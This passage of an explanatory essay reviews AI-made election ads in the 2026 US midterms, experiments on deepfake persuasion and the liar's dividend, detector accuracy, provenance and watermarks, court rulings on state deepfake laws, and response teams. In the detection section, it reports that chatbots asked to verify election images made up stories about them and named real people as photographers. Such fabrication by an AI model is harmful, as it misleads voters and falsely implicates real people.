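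Kapoor and Narayanan's main explanation is that misinformation depends more on demand than supply. People look for stories that fit what they already think, and they don't need a polished video to accept one. Simon and Altay, who study media and misinformation, agree and add that the source matters more than the quality. They argue that a blurry phone video shared by the BBC will have more influence than a sharp one from a stranger, and that AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy. The Irish video is a counterexample, because the forger copied the look of RTÉ, the country's most trusted newsroom, although anyone who turned on the real channel could discover the fake.

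### Paid advertisements in 2026

The US midterms of November 2026 were the first American elections in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made material. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published running counts and in September reported a total of at least $80 million (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Rogelberg reports the October figures. Deck (2026) gives a post-election total of $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

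| Count | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with no AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | not given | not given | not given |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 69% |
| October 11 | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 88% | over 70% |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90% | not given | not given |

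The 90% in the last row is hard to reconcile with the rows above. To raise the Republican share of ads from 81% to 90%, Republicans would have had to release about 200 more ads in the last three weeks while Democrats released none. The 90% may be a share of spending rather than ads, or it may come from a different count.

In 2024 the Wesleyan Media Project had found less than $50,000 of such spending. The growth is real, but the $137 million is an estimate of what sponsors paid to run ads that used any AI at all, even for a shot of a handshake that would once have been stock footage. It is not the amount spent on deepfakes of opponents. The project calls its numbers an undercount because it finds the ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's suspicions, all of which can miss good AI footage. Advertisers in Senate races spent about $463 million in the two weeks to October 11,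 more than three times what all the AI ads had cost up to that date.

Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republicans used AI more because their voters viewed the technology more favourably. Democrats also saw an advantage in refusing to make fake videos of opponents. Shuham reports that a Democratic training group advised candidates against making them, and Talarico made his refusal a campaign theme.

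Galston barely foresaw this use. He imagined a forger who hides, and proposed a team of experts to expose the forgery. But most sponsors of these ads were known candidates and political groups that paid to air them on television, and Paxton posted his on his own account. Telling viewers that the Talarico in the ad was a deepfake would have been correct and might have helped some of them, but they would still have needed an ordinary fact-check to learn which words were his. Ads like Paxton's are closer to a selectively edited attack ad than to a forged order to start a war, except that the candidate appears to speak the altered words himself.

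### Did the advertisements change votes?

After the election, NPR published a report by Maham Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. In it, Republican strategists explain, after heavy losses up and down the ballot, that campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. Republicans ran most of the AI ads, but their losses don't show that the ads failed. A party can lose because of prices or an unpopular president even if its ads work. For example, a candidate who gains one point from an ad and loses five to the national mood is still four points worse off. Nor would a Republican win have shown that the ads worked.

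NPR itself had been more careful in September. In *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, Brumfiel (2026) left open whether such ads would turn out voters. Washington Monthly (2026) had also been more careful in an article about the cartoonish AI ads for Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt, warning that one campaign is too little data for sweeping conclusions.

A proper test would show an ad to randomly chosen voters and not to others, then compare how the two groups voted. Researchers have done this many times with conventional campaigning, and Simon and Altay collect the results. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on American general elections and found an average effect of zero on candidate choice, then ran nine more of their own with the same result. An eight-month online advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had small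 effects on turnout. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how much those people liked the candidates.

These studies give a much better reason than the Republican defeat to think that NPR's headline is roughly right, but they don't quite settle it. An unusual ad could still work when the average effect is zero, and an effect too small for most experiments to detect can decide a very close race. The studies are also about persuasive ads, which makes them a poor guide to fakes like the Irish video and the New Hampshire robocall. Those were meant to make people think there was no reason to vote, rather than to change their opinion of a candidate.

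AI-made ads may also have hurt the candidates who ran them. A study reported in Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* found that viewers trusted such candidates less. In a poll of 1,568 likely voters that Shuham cites, about nine in ten called it completely unacceptable to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, with or without a disclosure. But it is easy to condemn a tactic in a survey, and Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people can know a video is synthetic and still come away disliking the person in it.

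### Are deepfakes more convincing than other fakes?

The political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested this in two experiments with 5,750 American respondents, reported in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). In the first, they invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren and randomly showed people the same material as a deepfake video, as audio alone or as text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed the scandal had happened, but the audio and the text convinced people about as often.

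The experiment supports half of Galston's prediction. He was right that many people would believe a deepfake, but the experiment gives no sign that video deceives people much more than a false headline does. It did not test what happens when the fake comes from a friend or when many accounts post it at once.

In the second experiment, people tried to tell real political videos from deepfakes. Party loyalty had little effect on how well they spotted the deepfakes but a large effect on how well they judged the real videos. People were more likely to call a real recording fake when it embarrassed their own side. Galston expected this pattern from voters in partisan bubbles, and it appeared without any prompting from politicians.

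### Does it work to call a real recording fake?

In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) summarise the main experiments on the liar's dividend. They surveyed more than 15,000 American adults in five studies between 2020 and 2022. Each participant watched a video or read a text about a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive. Some then read a response in which the politician called the story false and misleading, or a deepfake, and said that nobody can know what is true when there is so much misinformation. Others read an apology or a plain denial, or saw no response.

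The excuse worked when people read about the scandal in text. In one study, 44% of those who read about it said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the claim of misinformation. The claim worked better than silence or an apology, and it worked even on people from the other party. With video, the kind of evidence that had first made people worry about this excuse, the researchers found no benefit in most cases.

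This is the best evidence against Galston's ranking of the two dangers, but it is getting old. The last of the five studies ended in 2022, before most Americans had seen a good deepfake, and Schiff and colleagues say their latest study suggests that the excuse may become more effective as people learn more about deepfakes. The results are also compatible with those of Barari and colleagues. Partisans may doubt an embarrassing video as soon as they see it, in which case the politician's denial would add little doubt.

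In practice, claims that real recordings are AI fakes have had mixed success at best. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. The photograph was genuine. Thousands of people had been there, along with reporters, and news organisations quickly published other pictures and video of the crowd. A recording of a private event, such as Romney's dinner, would have been easier to deny. Some of Trump's followers no doubt believed him anyway. Simon and Altay write that no systematic research has yet shown the "it's just AI" defence widely succeeding in changing a major political story, and they doubt that it helps politicians much more than ordinary lying did.

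### Trust in everything else

Even if individual denials fail, people might slowly stop trusting recordings or news in general. Ridout worries that voters will decide they can't know what to believe and will believe nothing. Experiments only partly support this worry. Schiff and colleagues found that false claims of misinformation did not lower trust in the media. In an experiment that Simon and Altay discuss, people gave lower credibility ratings and were less confident in their own judgment after they learned that a clip was a deepfake. But each person saw only one short clip, and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted.

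*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer field experiment in Germany. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung showed a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-made ones. These readers became more worried about misinformation and trusted the news, including the Süddeutsche, a little less. Yet their daily visits to its site rose by 2.5% soon afterwards, and five months later they were slightly more likely than other readers to still subscribe. People who lose confidence in what they see may come to value a familiar newsroom more. But the participants already read a serious newspaper, so the result may not apply to Americans who think every newsroom favors the other side.

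Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, still ranks the dangers as Galston did. He told Axios in September 2026 that the main harm is not that AI content will dupe people, and that he worries more about bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake. He added that people may also care less about what is true as they consume more artificial media. The experiments so far don't support his view about video, but they can't rule it out, because they measure how voters react to a recording that has already come out. They don't cover cases where a newspaper withholds a genuine tape because it can't prove where the tape came from.

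## 2023 to 2026: what became of detection, law, platform rules and response teams

A newspaper with a genuine recording has to convince people that it isn't forged. Running it through a detector is the quickest option, but most detectors are much better at recognising forgeries from a few years ago than current ones.

### Detectors and current fakes

Facebook's 2020 contest had already shown that detectors struggle with unfamiliar clips. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors again, using files that people suspected were fake in 2024. Many came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service where several of the researchers worked, and others came from X posts that users had flagged. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images.

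The researchers ran nine free detectors on the collection. In earlier tests on academic data, the video, audio and image detectors had each averaged above 0.9, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. On the new files, the three averages fell to between 0.51 and 0.55. Many older test sets contain videos that are fake throughout but altered only in the face, while actual forgers may leave some faces alone or change an object in the scene. Forgers also add music, and the audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, even after the researchers had retrained them on part of the collection.

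Commercial detectors did better. The best were right on 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio clips. The audio figure is inflated because when the researchers couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. When the best image detector called a picture fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes. It could therefore help expose a fake, but a reporter defending a real photograph would gain little from showing that the detector hadn't flagged it.

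Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, since their trained labellers disagreed on fewer than one item in ten. This estimate is probably too high, because two people can agree and both be wrong, and the collection leaves out files the team could not classify. The files were also harder to classify than average, since people tend to submit what they can't judge themselves. The test is therefore a good guide to what Galston's team of experts would have received, though not to online video in general.

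Some of the gap came from poor tuning. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, adjusted the settings of a simple free image detector and reached 81% on the same collection, close to the best commercial result. But *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes similar failures elsewhere. Leading detectors did little better than chance on one set of images that had fooled people, and most free detectors failed on another test after simple changes to picture quality.

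Detectors also flag some real pictures as fake. The head of ZeroGPT, which sells a detector, told NewsGuard in May 2026 that compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can all cause false alarms, and that news images from war zones often have several of these features. A politician who wants to deny a genuine photograph could therefore try several detectors and publish only a result that supports the denial.

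Many voters would ask a chatbot whether election material is real. Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how well that works. They used AI tools to make false election material, including a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a fake federal memo about ineligible voters, and then asked chatbots whether the items were authentic. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves. Lawrence Norden, another of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that some chatbots made up stories about the images and named real people as the photographers.

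Google's Gemini improved after August 2, when a California law began requiring AI companies to mark the images their tools generate. Norden found that it now checked an image's metadata and indicated when the result was inconclusive. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most other chatbots still weren't checking for the marks in October.

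### Signed records and watermarks

These marks are a form of provenance, a verifiable record of where a recording came from and how it changed. Detectors become less reliable as forgeries improve because they have to infer forgery from the picture or sound. Better forgeries don't affect a provenance check, which reads information that a camera or program added earlier.

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include camera makers, news organisations and AI companies. Its signed records, called Content Credentials, work like this:

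1. A camera or AI program notes how it made the file and computes a fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the content.
2. It signs the note and the fingerprint with a secret cryptographic key and attaches them to the file.
3. An editing program that supports the standard adds a signed entry for its own changes.
4. Anyone who receives the file can use software to check the signatures and compute the fingerprint again. A mismatch means that somebody changed the content without recording it.

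Having the recording device sign its files is the most promising remedy for false denials of real recordings. If the device at Mitt Romney's 2012 dinner had done this, the signature could have shown that nobody had altered the disputed minute. But a signature can't show that a scene wasn't staged, and many genuine recordings have no signature.

Content Credentials also get lost easily. The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file carried credentials, and posted it on eight social platforms. None kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube showed any sign of where the video had come from.

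A watermark is harder to lose because it is a faint pattern in the content itself. In the summer of 2026, a fake picture circulated that showed Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, in distress and covered in tubes. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found Google's watermark, SynthID, in the image, and that the watermark had survived screenshots. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announces that the company is adding SynthID to its own images. But a forger can choose a program that adds no watermark, so finding none doesn't show that a picture is real.

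The check can also go wrong. In January 2026 The Intercept asked Gemini about a doctored picture of a person crying that the White House had posted. Gemini's first answer was that the picture contained SynthID markers, but its answer in a later test was that Google's AI had not made it. In October Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool.

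Some images are neither simply "real" nor simply "fake". Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* describes a photograph of a Scottish National Party event in which the writing on the signs had turned to gibberish. The event took place, and other photographs show much the same scene. The party said it had edited the picture quickly to make a sunlit billboard clearer, but did not say whether it had used AI. It insisted that the people were "100% real". Labelling such a picture "made or edited with AI" might be accurate but could still lead many viewers to think the event was invented.

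### State laws in court

In 2020 only California and Texas had laws on election deepfakes, but by the end of 2025 more than half the states did. Most are disclosure laws, which require a label on AI-made political material but do not ban it (The American Prospect, *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*, 2026). Most AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms still had no disclosure, although not every ad was subject to such a law.

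California went further in September 2024 with two new laws. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes that users reported. AB 2839 allowed candidates and others to sue people who knowingly distributed deceptive election material. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a campaign ad using a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, notes in its account, *Kohls v. Ellison*, that Governor Gavin Newsom had singled out the parody as illegal under one of the laws.

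Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025, for different reasons. He ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the liability shield for online services. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on that ground alone, and Mendez did not decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment. The state's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in March 2026, when Cahill Gordon & Reindel (2026) filed a brief for X's side arguing that two parts of Section 230 each block the law.

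Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 in October 2024, writing that people could answer false speech with more speech, and that the label the law required on a parody like Kohls's would fill the whole screen. In his final ruling, he held that the law violated the First Amendment by singling out speech for its content.

Minnesota's law has lasted longer, although it is harsher. It criminalizes spreading a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the consent of the person shown, if the aim is to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the law on February 9, 2026. The court agreed that Kohls had no standing to sue. The other plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited 16 months before asking for urgent relief,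 according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Weld's *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025) reports that a judge had ruled against X two months earlier, also over standing. These rulings let Minnesota keep enforcing the law, but none found it constitutional. Kohls's case was then put on hold for possible coordination with X's.

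Galston predicted that an outright ban would probably be unconstitutional, and the AB 2839 ruling supports him, though it comes from a single trial judge. Narrowing Section 230, as he favoured, would remove the obstacle that stopped AB 2655, but that law might still fail. A duty to take down political posts would face many of the same free speech objections as AB 2839, and Mendez did not rule on those objections to AB 2655.

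### What federal agencies and Congress did

Galston also expected little from federal agencies. He was right about the Federal Election Commission, which declined in September 2024 to write a rule on AI in campaign ads. The commission said that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies regardless of the technology used.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did more, because an older law already covered the New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden. Making the fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). Less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls cover AI-made ones, a decision that New Space Economy's *How Do Misinformation and Disinformation Differ and How Has AI Changed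 Them* (2026) dates to February 8, 2024. It later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million for disguising their origin, and the phone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges in 2025. The FCC could act because the recording went out by phone and investigators traced the sender, but the robocall rules would not have applied to an anonymous post on a social network.

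Congress can make exceptions to Section 230, and it has ordered platforms to remove one kind of deepfake. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, bans publishing sexually explicit images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reported in 2026 that neither chamber had considered a bill on AI-made images unrelated to sexual abuse. Federal law still protects individual victims more than it protects elections, as it did when Galston wrote.

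### Platform promises

In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference. They promised to work on detection and provenance, address deceptive election material on their services and be open about their policies. The accord resembles the voluntary pledge Galston wanted, but it has no outside team whose verdicts the platforms would have to follow, so each company still decided for itself what to label or remove.

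The accord covered only the 2024 elections. Norden told Hendrix in August 2026 that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that he knew of no recent reporting on whether the companies were keeping their promises. He thought a changed political environment had freed them from pressure to do so. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the American Prospect that platforms should renew the commitments.

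In July 2024 Facebook's parent company, Meta, stopped removing videos merely for being convincing fakes, as Facebook had done under a rule it adopted in 2020. Meta began relying on labels instead, but it can still remove a fake that breaks another rule, such as the ban on misleading people about voting.

AI labels can only help if platforms apply them, and two audits by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that they often don't. In the autumn of 2025, Indicator put 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. Its second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, came out in March 2026 and used more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

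Part of the problem is that companies mark their files in different ways. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that Meta's image tool writes its mark in a format that Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's tools. The makers of these tools had tried to mark their files, so the platforms would presumably do worse when a forger removes the marks.

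California and the European Union have started to replace voluntary commitments with legal requirements. The California AI Transparency Act applies to AI companies whose generators have many users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Since August 2, 2026, these companies have had to include provenance data in their tools' output and offer the public a free detector for it. For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator checked 13 large providers that month and found no public detector at seven of them. Only one of the available detectors recognised every image from its own company's tool. A few weeks is a short time to judge a law, but the companies had known the requirements for almost two years.

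Labeling every fake would not undo all the harm. The psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos in which someone seemed to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing, and warned some of them that the video was fake. The warnings helped, but many people, including some who believed the warning, still relied on the confession when they judged the person. The participants had no party loyalty to the person in the video, so the experiments don't show how well a warning would work on a fake of a well-known candidate. The results are still a problem for Galston's plan, because his team's main product would have been a warning, and most viewers would have seen the video before the warning reached them.

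### Three teams that judge suspected fakes

Nobody built the team Galston proposed, but several groups have done similar work. The longest-running is the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which the human rights organisation WITNESS launched in March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers send it difficult cases, and volunteer specialists from universities and companies examine them. In *Expression of interest*, a form for people who want to join, WITNESS promises "a timely assessment" but sets no deadline.

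The force's caseload has been small. During its pilot, about 40 experts looked at dozens of clips and investigated six important cases in depth, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Shirin Anlen, who managed the project, said audio fakes seemed the easiest to make and the hardest to detect. In 36% of the force's cases, some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result, often because the file was compressed or the tools had not been trained on similar material. WITNESS (2025) adds that the tools are very accurate when a person speaks clearly into the camera with no background noise, but that most of the suspicious files don't meet those conditions.

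The force also investigates claims that real recordings are fake, a problem Galston's plan neglected. In April 2023 the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, said that two leaked audio clips of him criticising his own party were fabrications. The news site Rest of World took the clips to the force, whose experts judged the second authentic but could not settle the first. By the time the site published this in July, the minister had already lost the finance post. Experts can therefore sometimes refute a false denial, but here their findings were incomplete and came too late to affect the political outcome.

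TrueMedia.org was faster and open to more people. It began serving journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and the general public that September. Users pasted in a link or tagged its bot on X, and the service ran the file through detectors from several companies, which could take only minutes. People then checked some of the results. Chandra and colleagues describe a team of seven who could label a file "real", "fake" or "unknown". They looked for the original source, earlier fact-checks and signs of AI. Camp.org, the foundation of an Uber co-founder, funded the service. TrueMedia.org closed in January 2025, soon after the election it was built for, and released its software for others to use.

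India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit accepts suspicious audio and video from anyone with WhatsApp. An alliance of Indian fact-checkers launched it in March 2024, weeks before the general election, with support from Meta. Its staff combine detection software with the opinions of outside forensic experts, and partner newsrooms can use the findings in their own fact-checks. A public tip line can catch fakes that circulate only in private messages, where a candidate might never see them, but the staff must sort through everything the public sends.

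These groups show that much of Galston's plan was practical. Specialists from rival institutions will work together, and journalists will send them files. None of the three groups needed the political parties to agree, which suggests he made his plan harder than necessary by depending on both parties and their candidates. But a 24-hour deadline looks unrealistic for the hardest cases, and no group has persuaded platforms to remove whatever it judges fake. Paying for such a team between elections is also difficult. WITNESS was still handling new cases in 2025 (Tech Policy Press, *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, 2025), but it had warned that any expansion would depend on its own and its partners' resources.
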